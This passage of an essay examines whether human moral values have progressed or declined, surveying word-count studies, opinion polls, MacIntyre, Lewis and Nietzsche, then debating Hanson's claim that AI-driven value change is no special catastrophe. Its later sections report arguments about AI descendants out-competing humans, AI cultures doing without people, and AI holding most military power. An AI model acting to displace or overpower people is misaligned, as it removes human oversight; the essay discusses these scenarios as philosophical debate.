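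In an early version of his study, Jetter found that universal words became less common in every language. In American English, they fell from 0.39 per cent of all words in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 0.33 per cent in the 1990s, while communal words rose from 0.65 to 0.72 per cent. The long decline remained when he looked only at fiction in English, or left out the three most frequent words. In the published version, Jetter (2026) reports the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books. He also tested Pinker's idea that reason widens moral concern, by counting words such as "because" and "effect". When these became more common, universal words did too, but communal words increased even more.

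This is a problem for anyone who expected moral language to show a steady widening of concern, but word counts are a poor measure of whom people care about. A slaveholder who wrote about justice and about protecting "his people" would have used universal words, while a campaigner who described a slave ship in detail might have used few. By Jetter's count, universal words make up 0.26 per cent of the New Testament, a smaller share than in American books of the 1990s, though few people would call the New Testament's morality less universal.

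Writing styles have changed as well. Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac found a shift from abstract to concrete words in a study of nearly 3,000 nineteenth-century British novels, according to a blog post with the same title as Jetter's paper, *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025). Such a shift could make words like "justice" less common without any change in values. Looking only at fiction wouldn't remove this problem, since the shift occurred in fiction.

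The trend wasn't steady either. Universal language became more common again in American and British English, French and Italian in the later twentieth century, so anyone who looked only at books from 1950 onwards would have reported the opposite trend. Jetter thinks this rise may be why people now believe that moral concern has been expanding, since by his measure it has expanded in their lifetimes.

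In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues tried to get closer to what words meant to people. Their system, HistMoral, uses experiments in which people say what a word brings to mind. "Smoking", for example, makes people think of "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". A concept has high moral relevance if many of the words people associate with it are moral. Nobody ran these experiments in the 1850s, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the associations from the writing of each period. They did this for more than 20,000 concepts in American English, decade by decade from the 1850s to the 2000s.

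The estimates correlated at 0.67 with the moral relevance scores of participants in word experiments between 2011 and 2018. For earlier periods, the researchers could only check whether the results made historical sense. They found, for instance, that countries and alliances acquired more negative moral associations when they were at war.

Diseases gained moral relevance, while gods, ghosts and other supernatural beings lost it. Related concepts tended to change together, so 20,000 concepts provide far fewer than 20,000 independent tests of random change. People might moralise a disease because they feel obliged to treat the sick or because they blame them for being ill, so greater moral relevance is not in itself moral progress. The scores would be more useful for Schwitzgebel's test if someone first decided which changes would count as improvements and then checked how many had occurred.

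### The recent fall in support for gay rights

The rise in support for same-sex marriage in the United States has been one of the clearest trends in surveys of moral opinion, but it has stopped. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65 per cent in May 2026. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent, the lowest since 2016.

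According to the Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026), Gallup interviewed 1,001 people, with a margin of error of 4 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage barely exceeds that. Measuring from the highest year also exaggerates the fall, just as reporting the most changed of 26 values exaggerates a trend. But Gallup found small declines in several successive polls, and the nine-point fall in moral acceptance is harder to attribute to chance.

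Most of the change was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 to 37 per cent between 2022 and 2026. Support fell by six points among independents and stayed at 87 per cent among Democrats. Some of this could reflect people changing parties, since Gallup interviews different people each year. If Republicans did change their minds, they are no longer following liberals along the same curve, contrary to what Eriksson and his colleagues would have expected. Under moral argument theory, conservatives could move back if they mostly hear from opponents of a view, and Gallup notes that conservative leaders have campaigned against diversity programmes in recent years.

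There are signs of a similar shift elsewhere. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 19,019 adults in 26 countries. In the 23 countries with earlier results, average support for companies that promote equality for LGBT people fell from 49 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2025, and was 42 per cent in 2026. Support for letting transgender athletes compete according to their gender identity fell from 32 to 22 per cent between 2021 and 2026. Someone could change their answer to either question without thinking less of gay or transgender people, for example by coming to believe that some athletes have an unfair physical advantage.

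Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose 44 points after 1996 and has so far fallen six points from its peak. Schwitzgebel's theory of progress allows for temporary setbacks of this size, so a few years of decline can't refute it. But the theory would be untestable if every setback counted as temporary. Its defenders should say in advance how far support would have to fall, and for how long, before they would abandon the theory.

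### What a direction leaves undecided

Schwitzgebel added to his post a suggestion by François Kammerer that history might have an arc that isn't moral, for example because capitalist societies dominate others. A commenter made a similar point about cooperation. If larger groups outcompete smaller ones, people's loyalties might widen from clans to tribes, nations and eventually humanity, and each step would be hard to reverse. Such values could be good, but the groups that held them would have won because they were large.

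A lasting liberal trend can be evidence against random drift without helping to choose between the other explanations. Suppose learning, wealth, selection and drift seem equally likely at first, and that such a trend would have a 90 per cent chance of occurring under each of the first three but a 10 per cent chance under drift. Seeing the trend should then lower the probability of drift from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent and raise each of the others to about 32 per cent, leaving those three equally likely. The trend would be weaker evidence against drift if societies had been copying one another or changing with momentum.

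Finding that a value is magnetic wouldn't show whether adopting it is moral progress either. Societies might keep democracy because they have learned that it is better, or because voters won't give up their power.

Exceptions to a trend are sometimes more informative than the trend itself. Values in Canada and Hong Kong moved apart even though the two had similar incomes and growth, so wealth alone can't explain the divergence. The largest single drop in Americans' moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations came between 2022 and 2023, while the economy was growing. Selection between societies is far too slow to explain a change in one year. Learning might explain it, but only if Republicans encountered a good new argument or new evidence that year that Democrats missed.

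## The view that modern values are a decline

Some critics agree that values have moved in one direction for centuries, but think people lost more than they gained. This view differs from Hanson's worry that modern values are maladaptive, since maladaptive values can still be good. It also differs from the everyday complaint that people have become ruder and less honest, which is about conduct rather than values. For example, a man who neglects his elderly father and feels ashamed still believes he should care for him.

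### MacIntyre on the fragments of morality

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a world where mobs wreck laboratories and a government stops science teaching. Later, people try to revive science from torn pages. They argue about mass and relativity, but nobody knows the theories and experiments that gave those words their meaning. MacIntyre thinks modern people talk about morality in much the same way.

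MacIntyre thinks modern morality has lost an idea of what human beings are for. We can call a watch that loses an hour a day a bad watch because we know what watches are for. Aristotle thought that people have a purpose too, and moral rules told them how to get from what they were to what they could become. Enlightenment philosophers kept many of the rules but dropped the purpose, and failed to find anything else to support the rules. In *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, Mahon quotes an early essay in which MacIntyre describes the change in four stages. People were first told "Do this, because it will bring you happiness", then that God commands it as the way to happiness, then only that God commands it, and finally just "Do this".

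MacIntyre thinks this is why modern moral arguments never end. One side appeals to rights and the other to equality, and they share no way of weighing the two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he calls the result a "culture of emotivism", in which people use the language of objective morality to manipulate one another and disguise arbitrary choices. If he is right, people didn't adopt liberal values in response to reasons, because they no longer had a framework in which anything could count as a good moral reason.

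However, some modern moral arguments did end. People with very different outlooks came to agree that nobody should own slaves. MacIntyre could answer that people can agree on a conclusion without sharing any reason for it. But a shared idea of human purpose didn't guarantee good values. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval philosopher whom MacIntyre came to follow, had such an idea and thought that obstinate heretics deserved death.

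### Lewis on shaping later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis used the Chinese word *Tao*, or "way", for a moral tradition that he believed all the great cultures share. He thought people could improve it from within. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they wouldn't want done to themselves, and Lewis considered the Christian rule to treat others as you would like to be treated a real advance on that. He compared such reform to persuading someone who likes fresh vegetables to grow their own, and throwing out the whole tradition to telling them to eat bricks.

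Lewis feared what would happen if people who had thrown it out could decide what everyone else valued. His argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses at length, runs roughly as follows:

1. Each new power over nature gives some people power over others, including people not yet born.
2. One generation may eventually control heredity and education so well that it can choose the values of all its descendants.
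3. If its leaders regard values as natural facts to manipulate, no value can guide their choice.
4. So they will follow their own impulses, and everyone after them will live with the results.

Lewis accepts that parents and teachers have always shaped children. A Roman father who told his son it was sweet to die for Rome was passing on something he believed himself, as a grown bird teaches a young one to fly. If he had said it without believing it, because such sons were useful, he would have been more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for his own purposes.

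The third step is the weakest. A mother who learns that natural selection gave her the tendency to love her son doesn't usually stop loving him. Carlsmith considers leaders who remain committed to honesty and kindness but regard these commitments as their own preferences. He suspects that Lewis would still call them tyrants, because they would impose their wills on later people without answering to any standard above both groups. But that objection is to how they rule, and it doesn't show that their values would be worse.

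Lewis also doubted that history contained a single powerful man who had stepped outside traditional morality and then used his power kindly. This is hard to check, because one could always say that a kind ruler had never left the tradition. Lewis was mostly warning about the future. The abolition of slavery could count, by his standards, as an improvement within traditional morality.

### Nietzsche on equality and pity

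Lewis used Nietzsche's ethics as his example of a morality that merely threw out the old one. Nietzsche saw the tradition that Lewis defended as itself the decline. As Prescott-Couch reads him, Nietzsche objects to the morality of equality and compassion mainly because it expresses bad character traits and has harmful effects, rather than because it is false.

Nietzsche thought hardship had produced everything great in human beings, so trying to abolish suffering would diminish humanity. He also thought pity spreads misery, because the person who feels it suffers too. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* he describes the "last man", who is comfortable, cautious and no different from his neighbours, and believes he has invented happiness.

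If Nietzsche was right, societies should produce fewer exceptional people as they become more equal. Exceptional people are hard to count, but inequality clearly held some of them back. Emmy Noether, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, had to lecture under a male colleague's name for several years because the University of Göttingen wouldn't give a woman a teaching post. Nietzsche might reply that he cared about greatness of character rather than theorems. He would then need a way to recognise it that didn't already assume that egalitarians lack it. Even if equality did reduce greatness, that would be a decline overall only if the greatness of a few matters more than the lives of everyone else.

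### Duty, piety and family loyalty

A more modest complaint is that liberty has weakened people's sense of duty, their piety and their loyalty to their families. Someone who is free to divorce, move away or leave the church can treat all three as optional. Sauer discusses two American writers who make this kind of complaint. Charles Murray thinks that honesty, hard work, marriage and religion made the United States successful and that many Americans are losing them. Patrick Deneen wants families to go back to making more of what they need.

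Scott Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, reports that American church membership fell from 75 to 50 per cent between 1940 and 2020, while the share of men of prime working age outside the labour force rose from 3 to 12 per cent. Positions that people defend by appealing to authority, loyalty or purity have also tended to lose support worldwide. But not all of this is evidence of a change in values, since a man without a job may still admire hard work.

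Family loyalty may have shifted from extended family, such as cousins, to children more than it declined. The sociologists Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas estimated that mothers in 11 Western countries spent 54 minutes a day looking after their children in 1965 and 104 minutes in 2012, while fathers' time rose from 16 minutes to 59.

Whether such a trade is a loss depends on how much each value matters, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether values have improved. Suppose concern for strangers rises by three points on some scale while loyalty to relatives falls by two. Someone who weights them equally will see a gain of one point, but someone who thinks loyalty matters twice as much will see a loss of one.

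### Do people treat each other worse?

Most people think everyday conduct has got worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said morality had declined, and people were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. People made some exceptions; for example, 59 per cent of Americans said the treatment of African Americans had improved.

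Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked 387 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various times.

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants ranged in age from 18 to 69, but on average they thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, found the same pattern among 533 people but didn't test whether the belief was true.

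Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether conduct had declined using 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Surveys had put these questions to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. They also cited a finding that Americans cooperated more in a laboratory game in 2017 than in 1956.

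"The Illusion of Moral Decline" suggests that two biases make morality seem to be declining. People notice bad behaviour by strangers more than good behaviour, and the news reports a lot of it. Bad memories also tend to fade or soften faster than good ones. The present therefore looks bad, and the past looks better than it was. This would explain why people see no decline before their own birth, since they have no memories of that time. It also predicts that people will see less decline among those they know well, and participants thought that individual acquaintances had become slightly kinder and more honest since 2005. However, people may have other reasons for thinking well of their friends.

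Alexander objects that most of the evidence about conduct covers only 2000 to 2015. He also points out that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in roughly fifty years, which Mastroianni and Gilbert treat as a negligible change. Their statistic does make large changes look small. If trust fell steadily from 45 to 30 per cent, the variance of the yearly averages would be:

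0.15² / 12 ≈ 0.0019

The variance of individual yes-or-no answers would be about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. The year would therefore explain only 0.8 per cent of the variation, which matches the reported figure. Alexander is right that this isn't negligible. But trust is a belief about how others behave, so the same two biases could have lowered it.

Evidence about empathy is mixed. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* (2025) reports that students' ratings of their own empathy fell in China over the decade to 2019 and in the United States between 1979 and 2009. But the psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues later found that the American ratings had been rising again since about 2008. The growth of factory farming is a clearer case of worse conduct, though most people who object to it want modern concern for animals to go further.

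### Valuing kindness and living up to it

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States and Britain how much people today and a century ago valued being kind and honest, and how well they lived up to those values. Participants thought both had declined. About half then talked with an AI model trained only on English text from before 1930 and tried to predict its moral judgements. The rest did the same with a modern model.

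Participants who used the old model lowered their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, and the perceived decline disappeared. Those who used the modern model lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. But participants hadn't necessarily learned the truth about the 1920s. One possible topic was whether a married woman should take a job if her husband could support her. If the old model gave an old-fashioned answer, and participants concluded that people then cared less about kindness, they were judging the past by modern standards.

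Even good evidence that people are as kind as ever wouldn't answer MacIntyre or Deneen. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out matters such as going to church, because Americans disagree about whether they are moral. They begin with the Roman historian Livy, who lamented moral decline two thousand years ago. Alexander replies that morality for Livy included honouring the household gods and being willing to die for Rome. By those standards, Livy would think modern Americans much worse than the Romans he complained about.

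Alexander suggests that people absorb the morality of their childhood and then watch others stop trying to follow it. This explains why the decline seems to people to start when they were born. It doesn't as easily explain why people think strangers have become less kind while their own friends have become kinder.

### Sauer's case against decline, and a reply

Sauer thinks the case for decline is weak. He says that what pessimists call decline is often only slower growth, and that people naturally lean towards pessimism. They notice sudden disasters more than gradual improvements, and they best remember their lives between the ages of 15 and 30, when life was exciting. He also denies that mental illness has become more common, and thinks doctors now recognise more of it. This claim is less convincing for young people, because the share of American high-school students who told the Centers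 for Disease Control and Prevention that they felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 28 per cent in 2011 to 40 per cent in 2023, though greater openness may explain part of the rise.

As evidence of progress in values, Sauer points to greater tolerance, freedom and protection of minorities, and says that even the most ardent pessimists don't deny that this is progress. But Nietzsche did deny it, and MacIntyre thinks that liberalism, in the name of individual freedom, destroys the communities in which people learn to reason well about how to live. Sauer's list consists of liberal values, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that they are the right measure of progress. The psychological biases Sauer describes don't explain away MacIntyre's view either, because it rests on a history of moral philosophy rather than on nostalgia.

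The same reply works against the critics, because judging the present by medieval standards is as circular as judging the Middle Ages by ours. MacIntyre sees this problem. According to EBSCO's summary of *After Virtue*, he argues that history can vindicate the Aristotelian tradition, partly because that tradition can explain why the Enlightenment failed to find a basis for morality. This is a fair test, but liberals can try to pass it too. They can argue that Aristotle defended slavery because he never had to answer to slaves. MacIntyre rejects what Aristotle said about slaves, so he accepts at least one change that liberals count as progress.

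Few critics would bring back everything they think people have lost. Nietzsche told conservatives that nobody is free to walk backwards like a crab. MacIntyre, who rejects modern conservatism as well as liberalism, puts his hopes in small communities. Deneen does too, and expects them to use the openness of liberal society while they grow. Sauer finds Deneen's picture of children working for the household grim, but that doesn't show that Deneen's criticism of liberal society is wrong. It matters more that Deneen's communities would depend on a freedom that many older societies denied to dissenters.

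The Amish offer a partial test of whether people would choose such a life. Around 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults, which suggests that a life of duty, piety and close family ties can satisfy people who know it well. However, Amish children usually leave school at about 14, relatives may shun members who quit after baptism, and hardly any outsiders join. The case for decline would be stronger if people who had lived both ways, and could leave either without losing their families, mostly chose the older one. If they mostly chose the modern one, those who believe in decline would have to explain why the people best placed to compare the two were mistaken.

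## The argument that AI-driven value change is more of the same

Whether the last three centuries brought progress or decline, most people alive in 1700 would have disliked much of what their descendants now believe. Robin Hanson expects people today to dislike a future shaped by AI in much the same way, and doesn't think this calls for special alarm. His case is a version of the analogy argument, which runs:

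1. Human values have changed greatly, and would go on changing greatly without AI.
2. We don't regard such change as a catastrophe.
3. Value change brought about by AI would be similar in the respects that matter.
4. So value change brought about by AI would be no special catastrophe.

The conclusion could mean that AI-driven value change wouldn't be a catastrophe, or only that it would be no worse than what would have happened anyway. The weaker claim doesn't depend on the second premise, and it could be true because both futures are terrible.

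Hanson defended the third premise as early as 2012, in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy what people value unless someone programmed them to preserve it. Hanson reprinted the warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and argued that the change made little difference. Human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and values have changed faster when power grew faster, so old people now live alongside younger people who are more powerful than they are and whose values seem stranger to them. He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would stop values from changing by controlling everything that shapes them.

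Hanson later put the point more bluntly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), writing that AI systems will literally be our descendants, because most of what shapes human behaviour now passes through culture rather than DNA, and people are giving AI their culture. His *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with those ancestors. In September 2026 he published a post called "Don't Other AIs".

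But calling something a descendant doesn't settle how we should treat it. Someone replied to the 2012 comment that one could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child. By Hanson's definition, AI systems are our descendants to the extent that they carry on our culture, so he can't use their descent to show that they will carry it on.

### Hanson's conversations with Grace and Mowshowitz

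In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations with several people who worry about AI, including the researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased these conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars* and warned readers not to take his sentences as quotations.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggests that core values such as experiencing happiness have stayed the same, and only people's ideas about how to get what they want have changed much. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that anyone can say which of their values are the core ones. Someone might accept that a favourite song will be forgotten as long as people still like hip hop, or that hip hop will disappear as long as people still like music, or even that music will disappear as long as something equally difficult and expressive replaces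 it. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

Grace replies that she can still recognise some futures as bad. Her example is a world that leaves out whatever she cares about, where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows, with nobody to enjoy it. Hanson thinks buyers would pay a little extra for AI systems that have experiences, so this outcome could be cheap to avoid. Grace suspects that people might prefer servants who feel nothing. Hanson's puzzle about songs doesn't undermine her example, because someone can be unsure how much change to accept and still know that this world goes too far.

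Mowshowitz has a different objection to the first premise. He thinks that most ancient Greeks or Egyptians, after the initial shock, would on reflection endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson lists what they would object to, such as our abandoning their gods, talking back to authority and putting romance before family. Mowshowitz thinks much of what they valued was practical. Someone who worshipped Apollo to get something in return would stop on learning that it didn't work. Hanson doubts that people saw their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to an end.

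They also disagreed about the speed of change. Hanson said that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that it could double every year without exceeding "our" ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy.

Faster economic growth could mean more value change within a human lifetime. Suppose values take one random step of 0.51, the size assumed in the earlier calculation, each time the economy doubles. A 75-year life would include five doublings at today's rate of one every 15 years, and 75 if the economy doubled every year. The typical distance between the values at a person's birth and those at their death would rise from 0.51 × √5, or 1.1, to 0.51 × √75, or 4.4, though the limits at -1 and +1 would shrink the larger figure. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, says he isn't sure why clock time should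 matter, rather than the number of events the main actors live through. But if those actors are AI systems, humans will still have to adjust within a single lifetime.

Speed aside, Hanson thinks people hold AI to a standard they would never apply to their grandchildren. Mowshowitz accepts this and thinks the partiality is justified, since he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AI to. He adds that most people who shared Hanson's expectations about AI would oppose building it. Hanson agrees, but says they would oppose almost any large change if they saw it coming.

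### Did anyone ever control the future?

Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) makes a related point about the fear that humanity will lose control of its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery and stricter divisions between men and women would follow. Nobody chose the modern world as a whole either. He argues that no generation can choose what comes after it as long as competition is strong or values drift a good deal.

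Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying. He thinks they should say more exactly what they fear, and offers three possibilities:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future for the first time.

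In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Garfinkel notes that these people may have no less control over the distant future than foragers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. All three outcomes could also occur with AI systems that do roughly what their users want, for instance if governments fail to cooperate.

So Garfinkel supports only part of the analogy. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers, even if neither group had any say. A commenter suggested that the cases also differ because, if AI will control the future one way or another, shaping that transition may be humanity's last chance to influence the future as well as its first. Foragers who disliked farming had no such chance, but their descendants could still change what farmers had made.

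### Four cases

Whether the third premise holds depends partly on how values changed in the past and how they would change through AI. If we suppose for simplicity that each process either tracks reasons or doesn't, there are four combinations.

| Past change | AI-driven change | Are they alike in this respect? | Is that reassuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked reasons | Would track reasons | Yes | Yes |
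| Tracked reasons | Would not | No | No |
| Did not | Would track reasons | No | Somewhat, though we might hate the result |
| Did not | Would not | Yes | No |

Suppose AI systems come to run most businesses and governments, and people stop valuing privacy. People may have given up slavery because they listened to what slaves said about it, and the systems may drop privacy only after learning what it protects and finding a better way to protect that. If so, anyone who trusts the first change has similar grounds to trust the second.

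If the systems drop privacy because firms that watch their customers make more money, abolition gives us no reason to trust them. The analogy fails here, but the result need not be a disaster. People might get on well without privacy, but only by luck, like the cows in Albersmeier's example that benefit from a virus.

In the third case, people came to value privacy for no good reason, perhaps because it was fashionable, and the systems discover that it does nobody any good. The change they bring about would be better founded than the one that produced our values, yet it might horrify us. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that evolutionary debunking arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values, and that an AI system might change its values in response to them. A system that accepts such an argument is tracking reasons if the argument is sound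 and has made a terrible mistake if it isn't, and people who can't judge the argument may be unable to tell which.

The analogy is closest in the fourth case, where values changed arbitrarily before AI and AI would also change them arbitrarily. But a sceptic about moral progress who defends the analogy this way gives up most of the comfort it offered.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that past change tracked reasons and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that AI-driven change would. The chance that the two are alike, meaning that both track reasons or neither does, is then 50 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and the chance that both track reasons is 25 per cent. If each probability is instead 20 per cent, the chance that they are alike rises to 68 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), while the chance that both track reasons falls to 4 per cent.

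The table simplifies history. Reasons seem to have mattered more in the abolition of slavery than in the choice of polite words, and AI might likewise reason well about some questions and badly about others. In that case, anyone defending the analogy would have to argue it issue by issue.

### Why an arbitrary past is no comfort

If past value change was arbitrary, that supports the third premise but undermines the second. As the random-walk model showed, people would approve of the changes that led to their own values even if those changes were arbitrary. Their approval of past changes therefore gives them no reason to expect to approve of future ones.

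Carlsmith makes a similar point in reply to Hanson, who often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith agrees that we are, but says that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be just as glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. He thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then by his own standards it would have been a mistake for him to prevent abolition.

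Hanson can't easily use that answer, since he denies that reason had much to do with the change. As Carlsmith reads him, Hanson holds that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even on reflection, but that we should still follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith concludes instead that if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to try to influence human values as well as AI.

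More control also has dangers. Hanson warned in 2012 that stopping every team that might build AI with unapproved values would take a frightening concentration of power, and Carlsmith shares some of his unease. But Carlsmith rejects the charge of brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. The person who diverted the boulder hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

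Hanson doesn't find arbitrary change comforting either. He has spent years warning that human culture is drifting towards collapse, and in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes AI could help. Most people don't want market competition to control more of human life, but they might let it control AI, and he thinks competition would be strong enough to stop AI cultures from drifting. Laws that forced AI to share human values would prevent competition from having this effect. A commenter objected that the most obvious way for AI cultures to adapt would be to do without people altogether.

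On this view, AI-driven change would be better than recent human change because selection would keep it adaptive. Hanson's optimism therefore depends partly on AI-driven change not being more of the same. That difference is reassuring only to someone who wants civilisation to last and grow whatever it comes to value. Hanson seems to want this. According to Lantz, he prefers descendants with very strange values who spread through the galaxies to familiar ones who stay near the Sun and slowly decay. He would regret AI only if he would have preferred humanity to live a while longer and then die out. A future of vast uniformity would disappoint him, but he finds such judgements hard to make.

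### Limits set by shared biology

Two processes of value change can both be arbitrary and still differ in how far they move values. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that spread the values of China in 2000 BC across the galaxy, although he doesn't share them. He thinks most human societies have been tolerable because human beings made them. Garfinkel agrees that biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems needn't share those biases.

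Suppose each of Schwitzgebel's 26 values still takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each generation, but human nature also pulls it a tenth of the way back towards some central point. The variance of each value then settles at:

0.1² / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.053

Two societies separated by a very long time would typically be √(2 × 26 × 0.053), or about 1.7, apart. Without the pull, the distance would reach 1.7 after only 11 generations and keep growing, to about 5.1 after a hundred if we ignore the limits at -1 and +1. Neither model makes values better or worse, but people who are content with societies up to 1.7 away could accept endless drift with the pull and still dread drift without it.

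Hanson replies that human nature has a much weaker pull on values than this. Lantz paraphrases him as calling human plasticity the main lesson of anthropology. In a post quoted in the discussion with Garfinkel, Hanson says he sees no obvious limit to the values culture can instil. Genetic engineering could loosen whatever limits there are, even without AI.

Hanson used the same reply against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. They argue that nobody can predict from an AI system's training what it will want once it is powerful. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek food and have children, but people ended up liking artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. Hanson objects that this argument is too broad, because it would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including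 human ones.

It does apply to them, but perhaps with less force. Human cultures vary enormously in what they demand, but the Greeks and Indians whom Darius questioned both cared about their dead parents. The Shakers' culture overruled the desire for sex, but their membership fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful now. Biology limits human values partly by giving people feelings and partly because groups that ignore those feelings have few children. Neither limit obviously applies to software that people, or other software, can copy.

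Hanson also argues that culture can give AI values like ours without shared biology, because companies make AI out of human culture and need it to fit into human jobs. He adds that children, too, learn to share our values by first having to act as if they did. Grace was unconvinced, and said that ChatGPT could only pretend, briefly, to care whether *Star Trek* was better than *Star Wars*. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. A child who learns to share can already feel hungry and left out. The fact that human values can change doesn't show whether AI systems have acquired anything that plays the same part, which requires evidence about the systems themselves.

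Human biology has not always kept value change peaceful, either. The Spanish conquest of Mexico changed its people's religion and much else, and within a century war and disease had killed most of them. The conquerors being human did not make that tolerable, so the second premise is false of some past changes. Hanson expects law and competition to restrain AI systems, as they restrain people who don't trust one another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that AI systems may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting people would still hold if AI had most of the military power.

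### If wealth, selection or decline explains the past

Garfinkel gives technology and economic growth more weight than random drift. He guesses that without them, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from one of 10,000 BC. If so, AI could be one more technology that changes values, as farming and industry were. But on the material account, the direction of value change depends on how people live, and AI may make their lives worse. *AI is Acceleration* predicts that once AI can do almost all human work, wages will fall below what a person needs to live. By Hanson's own theory of wealth and values, people with no income except wages should then become less liberal. He advises everyone to insure against losing their job. If people owned enough of the AI economy to stay rich, the theory would predict the opposite for them, though it doesn't cover what AI systems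 would value.

Cultural selection is the best support for the third premise. Hanson's most confident prediction, in Lantz's paraphrase, is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, which has been true of whatever survived in the past. But until now a value could last only if enough people who held it stayed alive and raised or recruited others. Slavery met this low standard for thousands of years, but the standard did rule out values that left no role for people. Values that spread by copying software wouldn't have to meet it.

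For now, people decide which AI systems to copy. A commenter on Hanson's post quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs, which breeders made friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. If people keep making these decisions, selection will favour whatever customers and regulators want. That would weaken the comparison with past cultural selection, because nobody bred human societies, but the outlook might be better.

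Anyone who thinks modern values are a decline will reject the second premise. MacIntyre or Lewis would be alarmed to hear that AI will do to us what the last three centuries did to our ancestors. They could still accept the weaker conclusion that AI is no *special* catastrophe, because they think one is already under way. Lewis might reject even that, since he most feared a generation with the power to fix its successors' values for good.

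## Whether AI systems have what moved human values

The analogy argument is reassuring only if value change through AI would respond to reasons, as some human change seems to have done. Accounts of the past name six things that moved human values: people listened to arguments, felt for victims, gave way to those they had wronged, learned from experience, found that reform required them to give up less, and copied one another. AI systems may have some of these and lack others.

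Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict vast amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it further to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Nearly everyone who writes about slavery today condemns it, so a model can learn to condemn it by copying them, without having anything that once led people to change their minds.

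### Judgements that depend on who is asking

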